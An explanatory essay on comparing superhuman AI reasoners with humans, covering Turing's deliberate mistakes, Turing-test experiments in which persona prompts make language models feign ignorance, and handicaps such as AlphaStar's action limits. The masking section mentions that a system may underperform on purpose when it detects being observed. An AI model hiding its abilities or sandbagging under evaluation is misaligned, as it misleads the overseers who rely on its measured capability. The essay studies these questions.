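# Comparing superhuman reasoners with humans: deliberate impairment and the limits of human-based tests

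## The question and the argument behind it

Evaluators commonly judge an artificial reasoner by comparing it with people. They give it questions that people wrote, mark its answers against a key that people checked, and report whether it scored below, at or above the human level. This method runs into difficulty with superhuman reasoners, which Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* takes to be systems far better than the top humans at a task. Such a system may look comparable to humans only when it performs below its best, and it is then unclear what the comparison measures.

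Long multiplication is the simplest case. An examiner at a keyboard asks an unseen respondent to multiply 3540675445 by 7076345687. If the respondent immediately gives the correct answer, 25,055,043,414,292,555,715, the examiner can be sure that no unaided person produced it. If the respondent takes ten minutes and gets a few digits wrong, it could well be a person, and a machine that behaved this way might pass for one.

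The multiplication comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which uses it as an example of the fairly lengthy operations that digital computers could already carry out. The same paper introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing expected critics to object that accuracy in arithmetic would reveal the machine, and he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

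A machine that passes as human by answering a multiplication problem slowly and wrongly can still multiply as well as before, so the examiner learns nothing about its full ability.

### What a human-calibrated test contains

A human-calibrated test is one whose questions, answer key, scale or pass mark depend on what humans can do. Most familiar AI tests are of this kind. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which criticizes the practice, finds that human performance is the main yardstick in benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for areas as different as language understanding and the game of Go.

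*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual benchmark as a collection of input and output pairs that people produce, sometimes with the help of algorithms, and in which the output is correct by design. Those outputs form the answer key, the answers that the test counts as correct. The key's reliability depends on how well it has been checked. A teacher can check a school sum in seconds, but the research-level mathematics in recent benchmarks can take an expert days to check.

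Evaluators then need a human baseline, the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in AI developers' model reports, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Without these details, "human level" might refer to a specialist with reference materials or to a layperson without them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI research too often relies on easily available participants, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

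That leaves the scale, which turns a count of right answers into a statement about the test-taker. Its meaning comes from a reference population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for a personality test. The designers begin with a theory, for instance that personality has five dimensions. They write items that should vary with those dimensions, give the items to a sample from the target population (in the paper's example, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89), and estimate how strongly each item reflects each dimension. They revise the items and repeat the trial until the statistics are satisfactory. The resulting scores are meaningful for members of that population, but interpreting anyone else's scores the same way requires new evidence. This is why nobody uses a university entrance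 exam to measure small children's aptitude.

Tests of ability can use a population in a similar way. Romero and colleagues start from a scale on which the share of the world's people who would succeed falls tenfold with each level. At least one person in ten can do tasks on the lowest level, between one in a hundred and one in ten can do tasks on the next, and so on.

### Capability and sanity

Evaluators who test a reasoner may want to measure its capability or its sanity. Capability is how difficult a problem the reasoner can solve under stated conditions. Sanity is whether its beliefs and inferences are sound or disordered. A person can have either without the other. For example, a poor chess player can be sane, and a gifted mathematician can be convinced that the neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts.

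A sanity test judges whether beliefs and inferences are sound, and it depends on human norms in a different way from an exam. An arithmetic examiner needs the right answer, while someone judging sanity needs a sense of what a reasonable person could believe in the circumstances and how far reasoning can depart from the usual before it counts as disordered. Researchers already give AI systems psychological tests that, unlike exams, have no right answers; Sühr and colleagues mention inventories for Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. These inventories measure traits and are far from being tests of sanity, but they also depend on a human norm.

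Turing, for a different purpose, distinguished two kinds of machine error. "Errors of functioning" occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed. "Errors of conclusion" are false propositions in its output. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" commits errors of conclusion even though every part works as designed. Turing added that a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction must sometimes reach false ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers a capability score but doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was faulty. To judge sanity, an evaluator has to examine how the reasoner arrived at the answer.

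The distinction between testing a reasoner's capability and testing its sanity matters more as the reasoner gets further beyond human ability. Evaluators may be unable to tell how much better than humans it is, but judging its sanity is a worse problem, because a conclusion that no sensible person would accept could be a delusion or a discovery.

### The argument and where it is open to attack

Deliberate impairment is any intended reduction of a system's performance below what it could otherwise achieve. The case that superhuman reasoners need it before anyone can compare them with humans has four steps:

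1. A reasoner is comparable to humans only if a human-calibrated test places it in the human range.
2. A reasoner far above humans, doing its best, falls outside that range or gets a result that nobody can interpret.
3. So evaluators will judge such a reasoner comparable to humans only when it is impaired.
4. From the impaired reasoner's result, evaluators can infer little about the unimpaired reasoner.

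The opening premise is close to a definition, and it matches how people talk about "human-level" AI. It sets only a necessary condition, so a defender of the premise can agree with Sühr and colleagues that a human-like score does not establish a human-like trait.

Step 2 covers two different outcomes. The instant multiplication is obviously outside the human range, but nobody can interpret the result in Manheim's medical example. An AI system finds a cancer on a scan where no human can see one, the finding is wrong according to the human-made answer key, and the system's score drops because it is better than the doctors. Only a follow-up of the patients could correct the record, and Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. More generally, Marro and colleagues argue that benchmarks stop working when people can no longer write hard enough questions, verify a proposed answer key, assess a complete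 answer, or tell a difficult question from an ill-posed one. Any of these is enough to damage a human-calibrated test. The scale also has a limit. If each level means ten times fewer successful people, a world of about eight billion runs out of people just short of level 10, and no human performance can define the levels above that.

The inference to step 3 is less secure than it looks. In the cancer example, the mistakenly deducted points could lower the system's score into the range of ordinary radiologists, and evaluators would then call it comparable to humans even though it was doing its best. The conclusion therefore needs a qualification, such as "judge *correctly*" or "judge *on a result they understand*". It also assumes that the test is fixed. Evaluators who find that a reasoner exceeds the top of their scale could build a different test instead of weakening the reasoner, and nothing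 in the first two steps rules that out.

In an argument about the speed of AI progress, AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* uses an analogy that also illustrates the last step. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may go no faster than a badly designed car, but the rocket car needs something like an afternoon of tinkering to become very fast, while the other car needs two centuries of engineering. Anyone who knew only their present speeds would think the two cars were similar. However, an evaluator who knows exactly what is wrong with the fuel tank can still infer a good deal about the repaired car, so the strength of this step depends on the kind of impairment and how well the evaluator understands it.

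If the argument holds, evaluators must either let the reasoner do its best and get a result that is off the scale or unreadable, or impair it and get a readable result about a weaker performance. Manheim's example of self-driving cars comes close to the second case. He writes that these cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, and accidents are easy to count. But the cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would remain safer than people at much higher speeds. They might be far better drivers than their accident record suggests. Manheim worries that dangerous capabilities could go unknown in the same way.

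### Three senses of "comparable"

Whether a superhuman reasoner must be impaired to be comparable with humans depends on what "comparable" means. It can mean that the reasoner is indistinguishable from a human, that it gets the same score as humans, or that it can be placed on the same scale as humans.

The imitation game's standard is indistinguishability, meaning that a judge cannot tell the system from a human. Under this standard the argument almost holds. Any superiority the judge can reveal through questions is a clue, so a system that is much better than people at arithmetic must hide this or lose, unless the judge never asks about arithmetic. Since the judge sees only the answers, the system can keep its full ability and change only what it types.

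Equality of score is a looser requirement, and a strong reasoner can meet it without being impaired, for uninteresting reasons. Manheim points out that humans and AI systems now both score perfectly on many tests. Such tests are too easy to show any difference between them. A total score also may not show how the test-taker reached it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to mix insight with surprising errors even within a single domain. Such a system could match the average human score without resembling any human.

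Personality tests give an even simpler example of equal scores. Many use a five-point scale and reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both raise the extraversion score. A respondent that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues cite a human reference sample with averages between 2.89 and 3.66 across the traits, so this respondent would appear normal. Language models (AI systems trained on text) that developers have tuned to follow instructions do repeat one answer in this way.

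On the remaining reading, two things are comparable if one measure covers both, however far apart they are. A bridge is comparable in length with a human foot. Romero and colleagues use much the same analogy to defend a scale anchored to people's abilities, with room for levels below, at and above the human one. Anyone who means this by "comparable" will reject step 1, because an unimpaired reasoner can be far above the human range and the comparison still has a result, which is the distance between them.

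This reading is the most attractive to an evaluator, but it requires strong evidence that the measure captures the same thing in both kinds of test-taker. Sühr and colleagues compare careless uses of human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number even though the arm has no pulse. The formal requirement is measurement invariance, which means that among test-takers with the same amount of a trait, the pattern of answers must not depend on which group they belong to. Measurements of length easily meet this kind of requirement for both feet and bridges. Experiments must determine whether measurements of reasoning ability meet it for humans and machines, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

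### Why the question is now practical

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that machines have outperformed humans on narrow tasks, including complex calculation, for decades. It says the change is that a single system can now perform plausibly in a wide range of contexts. As long as machines beat people only at tasks like multiplication, evaluators could check the results without addressing the philosophical puzzle.

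Events of November 2026 make that harder. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI system. According to *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, the version written for computers to check ran to more than 17 million lines. Several independent programs accepted it, while mathematicians began reconstructing the reasoning in ordinary mathematical language. In the same month Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, met the required standard on 41.25% of 240 real freelance projects, judged against work that paying clients had accepted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly reports that Epoch AI,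 a research organisation, tried six models on its own work tasks and none met its standard for employees.

This unevenness complicates the argument, in which "far above humans" describes a reasoner as a whole. Current AI is far above humans on some tasks but not on others. The same system may score beyond the human range on a mathematics test and within or below it on an office task, without being impaired in either case. The difficulty therefore arises on some tests before others, starting in the areas where human evaluators are least able to check the work.

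## Passing as human by making mistakes

If "comparable to humans" means that a judge cannot tell a system from a person, it seems that a superhuman reasoner must perform below its best to qualify. Turing accepted this in 1950, and builders of competition chatbots later acted on it. Researchers can now test to what extent it is true by experimenting with language models.

### Turing's deliberate mistakes

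Turing discusses mistakes in his reply to critics who list things that no machine will ever do, such as fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or make mistakes. He found the last item curious and wondered whether machines were any the worse for not making them. He answered the worry that flawless arithmetic would give the machine away by saying that it would deliberately make mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

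To pass as human, a machine has to make the kinds of mistakes people make. Turing thought that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. The wrong sum in his sample dialogue is suitable because someone adding 34957 to 70764 on paper would get the same answer, 105621, if they forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds. To make such mistakes on purpose, a machine needs some representation of how people add, as well as the ability to add.

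A less familiar passage in the same paper applies the idea to two machines. Turing imagines a digital computer that has to pass for a differential analyser, a machine that works with continuous quantities and therefore gives slightly inexact answers. An interrogator asks for the value of π, which is about 3.1416. Turing suggests that the computer choose at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06 respectively. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Since no human is being imitated, the computer needs impairment because it has to be indistinguishable from another machine, not because of anything special about people.

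A machine that makes mistakes to pass as human has to make them as often as people do. Suppose a person answers a question correctly with probability *p* and the machine does so with a higher probability *q*. The interrogator puts the question to one person and one machine. If only one gets it wrong, the interrogator takes that one to be the human, and otherwise guesses. This interrogator is right with probability 1/2 + (*q* − *p*)/2. If one person in twenty can do a sum in the time allowed and the machine always can, the interrogator is right 97.5% of the time. The interrogator's advantage disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so the machine would have to answer wrongly nineteen times out of twenty.

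Turing also saw that this might be unfair, and addressed the problem near the start of the paper. If a man tried to pass as a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, though nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can be built that plays the game satisfactorily. His reply makes a pass evidence of thinking and leaves a failure uninformative, but a machine can still fail for being too capable.

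Turing used a typed format to keep irrelevant differences out of the game. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A teleprinter hides a witness's looks and running speed, but the interrogator can still see how quickly and accurately the witness does sums, so the game penalises a machine for being better than people at arithmetic.

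### Artificial stupidity

Chatbot designers used deliberate mistakes long before their programs had much ability to hide. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, which won the first Loebner Prize contest for human-like chatbots in 1991, imitated human typing errors. *The Economist* headed a 1992 article on the contest "Artificial Stupidity", and the phrase became a name for deliberately adding errors to a machine's behaviour. In 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. Its designers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge.

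Stupidity served different purposes in these programs. Deliberate typing errors hide a real superiority, since computers don't make typing slips. They are therefore a mild case of masking, in which a system keeps its ability but shows less of it. Goostman's claimed age gave the judges an innocent explanation for what the program couldn't do. It didn't hide any ability, so passing the test this way is no evidence that superhuman reasoners need impairment.

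### Language models in the three-party game

Language models surpass humans, at least in breadth of knowledge, and may have to hide this to pass as human. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested several models in the original form of the imitation game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

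In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human witness and a machine witness on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which was human, stated a level of confidence and gave a reason. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They alternated between the roles of interrogator and witness, and 1,023 games remained for analysis after exclusions. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

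The machines were three language models (GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and the older GPT-4o) and ELIZA, a rules-based chatbot from the 1960s, which served to check that interrogators could detect a weak program. Each language model received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and the instructions that human participants had seen. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the 2025 preprint's words, this character lacks "expansive world knowledge". Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

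Every machine reply also arrived after a short delay, which grew with the length of the incoming message and of the reply. This delay masked the speed of even the machines with the minimal prompt, so the experiment included no fully unmasked language model.

The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would produce a share of 50%.

| Machine and prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
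|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses significantly more often than chance in both populations. The same model with the minimal prompt lost about two games in three. A prompt doesn't change the underlying model, so the difference of 37 percentage points cannot come from a difference in what the model could do.

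The models did not need the persona to pass with every group of participants. Among the Prolific participants, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa did significantly worse than chance with the minimal prompt. These comparisons rest on only 76 and 70 games, so they could easily have missed a moderate gap. The minimal prompt also told the models to pass as human, and that instruction alone might lead a model to hide its abilities.

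Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with conversations fixed at fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The replication shows that language models with the persona prompt can still pass as human in a longer conversation. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 needed the prompt, because both language models had it in every game.

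GPT-4o and ELIZA are at the bottom of the table. Interrogators picked them as human about equally often, although GPT-4o is far more capable. Some chose ELIZA because it did not fit their idea of an AI system. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's crude replies unintentionally made it seem human to some interrogators, which is the effect that designers of artificial stupidity aim for.

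### Ignorance as a sign of humanity

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts, 27% were about linguistic style and 23% were about how the conversation went.

However, verdicts were among the most accurate when the interrogator cited a witness's lack of knowledge. One participant picked a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know", and another picked a witness who had made an error. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an earlier study with a single witness per game, already included ignorance as a category of reason, alongside general and special knowledge.

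A plausible explanation is that people don't know most things and can't help showing it, while a language model has some answer to almost any question. A gap in knowledge is therefore good evidence that a respondent is human, unless the machine imitates such gaps well. Jones and Bergen say the model has to feign ignorance of topics that most people know little about. Telling it to know less is a crude way to do this, because it must also work out which facts a particular nineteen-year-old would lack, much as it must choose a plausible arithmetic mistake, but across every subject.

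This finding is the study's best evidence that superior ability gives a machine away, but it is a correlation. Interrogators who noticed a gap in knowledge may have been more skilful in other ways. The published comparison of reasons also combines games against machines with and without the persona.

### The separate effects of slang and ignorance

The persona prompt changed the length, spelling and tone of the model's replies, the character it played and the knowledge it displayed. Only some of these changes are impairments. A model that feigns ignorance performs below its ability, and so, to a small degree, does one that misspells words. Slang and introversion are only matters of style. If style caused most of the rise from 36% to 73%, the rise is weak evidence about the effect of hiding ability.

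In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen said the models were winning because they made mistakes as a human would. The experiment cannot establish that, because it compared whole prompts and did not vary mistakes separately.

The 12% figure puts a rough limit on how much hiding knowledge could have mattered. Even if GPT-4.5 won every game with knowledge or reasoning questions when it had the persona, and lost every such game when it didn't, those games would account for only 12 of the 37 percentage points between the two prompts. The limit is not exact, because a witness can also display too much knowledge in small talk, and interrogators may have asked knowledge or reasoning questions more often in some kinds of game than in others. But it suggests that most of the persona's effect had other causes.

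Other experiments suggest the same thing. Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that success varied widely with the prompt, and that most of the reasons judges gave for identifying a witness as a machine concerned its style or its social and emotional behaviour. They concluded that these were greater barriers to passing than intelligence in the traditional sense. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of individual people, cautions that judges' accounts of their own reasons suggest that style is dominant but do not establish that it causes their verdicts.

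To better isolate the effect of style, researchers have to change the style and keep the model fixed. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) came close to doing this. Fifty people each read fifty transcripts of conversations with a single witness, human or machine, and judged which it was. GPT-4o produced many of the machine transcripts under different prompts. Readers judged it to be human 30% of the time when it had a minimal prompt, 64% when it was told to be sarcastic and moody, and 84% when it was told to write informally and make spelling and grammar errors. The last figure was higher than the one for the real humans.

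Rathi and colleagues describe the sarcastic prompt as asking for a tone, not for errors, yet it more than doubles the rate for the minimal prompt. The further rise under the informal prompt could be due to the misspellings or to the informality. The experiment shows that a change of manner can be enough to produce a large effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect from feigned ignorance, because no prompt in this comparison was mainly about displaying less knowledge.

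Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tried to separate the cues statistically. They took 557 of the games that Jones and Bergen had released, leaving out those with very short conversations, and had GPT-5 rate each witness's side of the conversation on 32 traits. They then fitted a logistic regression, which used a weighted sum of the ratings to predict whether the witness was human. In the version with the sixteen strongest traits, brief and casual replies had a weight of 1.37 in favour of "human", compared with 0.71 for typos and informal grammar and only 0.12 for admitting ignorance and asking to learn instead of inventing details.

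These weights seem to conflict with the accuracy of verdicts that cited a lack of knowledge because the two analyses measure different things. Hasan and colleagues' formula predicts who was really human, averaged over all the conversations, while the accuracy figure covers only games in which an interrogator noticed ignorance and thought it decisive. A cue can be rare and still reliable when it appears. Admitting ignorance is also different from getting an answer wrong. The individual weights need careful interpretation too, since overlapping traits share the credit. Slang, for instance, had a slightly negative weight, perhaps because the persona prompt had told the machines to use it.

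The regression identified the witness correctly in about 77% of conversations, compared with 55% for the human interrogators in the same games. The two tasks differ a little, because the interrogators had to choose between two witnesses and the regression rated each one alone. Even so, the transcripts clearly contained information about which witnesses were human that the interrogators failed to use. The machines were indistinguishable from humans to these interrogators under these conditions, but they would have needed to imitate humans better to pass with a better judge.

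*HAL* also provides a clear example of masking. Hasan and colleagues used the score to train seven models to sound more human. In the model they examined most closely, the largest change was a shift to shorter, more casual replies. People who chatted with two models side by side more often judged the one with this training to be more human, and the models' results on other benchmarks stayed largely the same. Training can therefore make a model seem more human in conversation with little or no loss of measured capability.

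A Finnish experiment was designed to prevent judges from identifying the machine by its response speed or the length of its answers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had each judge question a person and ChatGPT 5.2. Both answers appeared on the screen at the same time, and an instruction kept the model's answer to roughly the length of the human's. The model also wrote its own role prompt, based on the game description that human participants received. In 36 games, 47% of the final verdicts were correct, 44% were wrong and 8% were undecided.

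The researchers had predicted the model would fail because its training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. It passed partly because the judges relied on language to identify it. They were wrong more often than right when they did this, especially when they took colloquial expressions as a sign of a person. They did somewhat better when they probed the known strengths and weaknesses of language models, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

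The study is small, so the lack of a significant difference from chance is weak evidence of indistinguishability. The reported spread of the verdicts is compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. The study also had no weak chatbot like ELIZA to check that these judges could identify a machine at all. It still bears on Jones and Bergen's conclusion, drawn from the failure of the minimal prompt, that even very capable models cannot easily infer which behaviour will look human. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently worked out enough of this by itself to write a usable prompt.

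Message length may matter less than the regression weights suggest. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a study in which people and several AI models conversed and judged one another, the models' messages averaged more than three times the length of the human ones. Message length also differed greatly between model families, but people detected them about equally well. On the separate question of whether abler models resemble people less, the study found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often people detected it.

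None of these experiments varies style and displayed knowledge independently. Doing so would require four versions of one model, combining a casual or formal style with either answering everything it can or feigning ordinary human gaps in knowledge. Interrogators would also have to ask enough difficult questions for the gaps to show. If the casual version that answers everything it can passed as often as the casual version with gaps, feigned ignorance would be unnecessary against that kind of interrogator. The evidence so far supports the claim that changes of manner can turn a failure into a pass, but the separate effect of hiding ability is unknown.

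### Cheap tricks and humanlikeness

A critic can say that the machines pass through superficial tricks, such as vocabulary and grammar that nobody expects from an AI system. Jones and Bergen partly accept this, since the interrogators paid so much attention to style. But they reply that in the three-party design, the machine competes directly with a real person in every game. Seeming plausible isn't enough, because to reach 50% the machine has to seem more human than that person half of the time. They conclude that a model can't succeed on superficial tricks alone, although it might fail for superficial reasons.

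The reply is right that ELIZA cannot follow an instruction to be a bored teenager, and that a model that keeps up such a character through a fifteen-minute conversation shows considerable skill with language. But including a human rival doesn't guarantee that the test measures anything deep. If interrogators decide mainly by style, the witness with the more convincing style wins, and the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

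Their broader answer is that the test measures humanlikeness and does not measure intelligence directly. A witness does well by fitting the interrogator's expectations of people and defying their expectations of machines, so a machine could be judged human more often than real people. This also makes it harder to call the two "indistinguishable". An interrogator who reversed every verdict about GPT-4.5 with the persona would have been right 73% of the time, so the machine and the people did differ in a detectable way. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary in how human they seem to strangers, and that a successful machine need only outdo most of them, much as it might write better poems than most of them.

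On this view, the standard changes with public opinion. In 1950, skill at mathematics or chess could look like the hard part of imitating a person. Now that computers excel at both, an interrogator may take the same skill as a sign of a machine. The penalty on ability that Turing worried about therefore depends partly on what interrogators have learned about computers, and it could change again. If people come to expect machines to feign ignorance, a gap in knowledge will no longer be good evidence that a respondent is human.

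A machine can also fail to pass as human because it lacks something humans have. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) set a machine the harder task of imitating one particular person in front of people who knew that person. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, interrogators preferred it to friends imitating the researcher, but in 13 of 20 rounds they chose the real researcher over the system. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The design does show that imitation can require adding knowledge as well as hiding it, since deliberate errors would not give the system another person's memories.

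An interrogator may judge a witness to be a machine because it was too good at something, too bad at something or merely odd in its phrasing, and the verdict doesn't reveal which. When interrogators ask questions that would expose a reasoner far above humans, it can pass only by hiding its ability, as Turing accepted. This is a limit of the imitation game, because a machine that fails by multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly has not shown a lack of intelligence. An examiner who wants to know how well a machine multiplies can set it a problem and check the product without requiring it to pass as human.

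## Kinds of impairment and what each one measures

A grandmaster who wants a close game with a beginner can find the best move and deliberately play a worse one. She can also give herself one minute for the whole game and the beginner an hour, play after two nights without sleep, or take her own queen off the board and then play as well as she can. Any of these would make the result closer, but what an onlooker can conclude from the score depends on which one she chose.

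The same options exist for machines. Masking is the equivalent of deliberately making a bad move. A resource limit restricts the time, actions, tools or computation a system may use. Weakening changes the system itself, for instance by making a chess engine search less far ahead or substituting a smaller model. Odds change the rules or starting position in the opponent's favour while the system plays at full strength. Resource limits and odds are both handicaps, meaning stated disadvantages under which the system still does its best.

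These categories overlap. A chess engine limited to examining a few positions per move has less computation and is also a weaker player. An evaluator mainly needs to know whether the system was performing as well as it could, and under what conditions.

### Masked ability

Masking is common in video games. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes advice to game programmers whose computer-controlled enemies have perfect aim. The enemies should miss their first shot, so that the player notices the attack without getting hurt, and only two should attack at a time in a fight against dozens. Their hit rate then reflects how skilled the designer wanted them to look. The persona prompts that help language models pass as human also mask ability, to the extent that they make a model feign ignorance.

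A masked result gives a lower bound on ability. If a system solves a hard problem, then barring luck it has the ability to do so, but evaluators can't tell from a failure what it could have done without the mask. An evaluator who knows exactly how the mask works can sometimes infer more. For example, if a designer makes a program with perfect aim miss three shots in four at random, anyone who knows the rule can infer the perfect aim from the 25% hit rate. A system may also choose to underperform, for example when it detects that people are observing it, which weakens any upper bound that evaluators draw from its score.

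### AlphaStar's actions and view

Resource limits are easier to interpret, as long as everyone agrees on what they limit. The AI company DeepMind had trouble with this in the real-time strategy video game StarCraft II. In December 2018, its system AlphaStar beat the professional players TLO and MaNa, each by five games to nil. DeepMind had restricted how fast AlphaStar could act, and judging by the raw figures, the humans seemed to have the advantage. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. Over the busiest five seconds, AlphaStar's rate was 495 per minute and MaNa's was 615.

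Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what MaNa and AlphaStar were doing when they acted fastest. MaNa peaked early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units, which had little effect. AlphaStar peaked in battle, when it gave precise commands to individual units. Korzekwa found that professionals playing each other usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in battle, and he could not confirm that anyone exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar never beat MaNa without a burst of nearly 500. It also saw the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from every player, while a human sees one screenful at a time. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than many critics supposed.

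MaNa won a later game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map. The restricted view may have contributed to the loss, but that version had also trained for only half as long, and MaNa found a flaw in how it managed its units.

DeepMind then tightened the limits with advice from professional players and the game's publisher. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a camera view, reaction delays, and a maximum of 22 separate actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, although they warn that such figures do not convert easily into the game's own count of actions per minute. AlphaStar played anonymously on the official online ladder and finished above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind (2019) described these as the same kind of constraints that humans play under, but Vinyals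 and colleagues wrote that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between humans and computers. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map, for example, which people can do less flexibly.

The ladder result therefore shows how well AlphaStar played under a particular set of limits. Such a score is not a guaranteed minimum for a system trained without the limits, even though a player can always ignore extra freedom. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the action limit by training further versions in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. Agents allowed fewer actions played considerably worse, but those allowed more also played worse. The researchers suggest that an agent with more actions may spend its training on refining small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

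### ARC-AGI-3 and the memory of GPT-6 Astra

Conditions can matter just as much for language models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games, each shown as a grid of coloured cells. Players receive no instructions and must work out what their actions do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by counting actions. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves.

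In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two main scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each came from a different harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

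The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning the model did, because each was the best result on its harness. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The worst result with the adapter was 34 percentage points above the best one without it. More reasoning didn't always help. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting, about half its score at "none".

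OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages from long games. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own runs with Astra.

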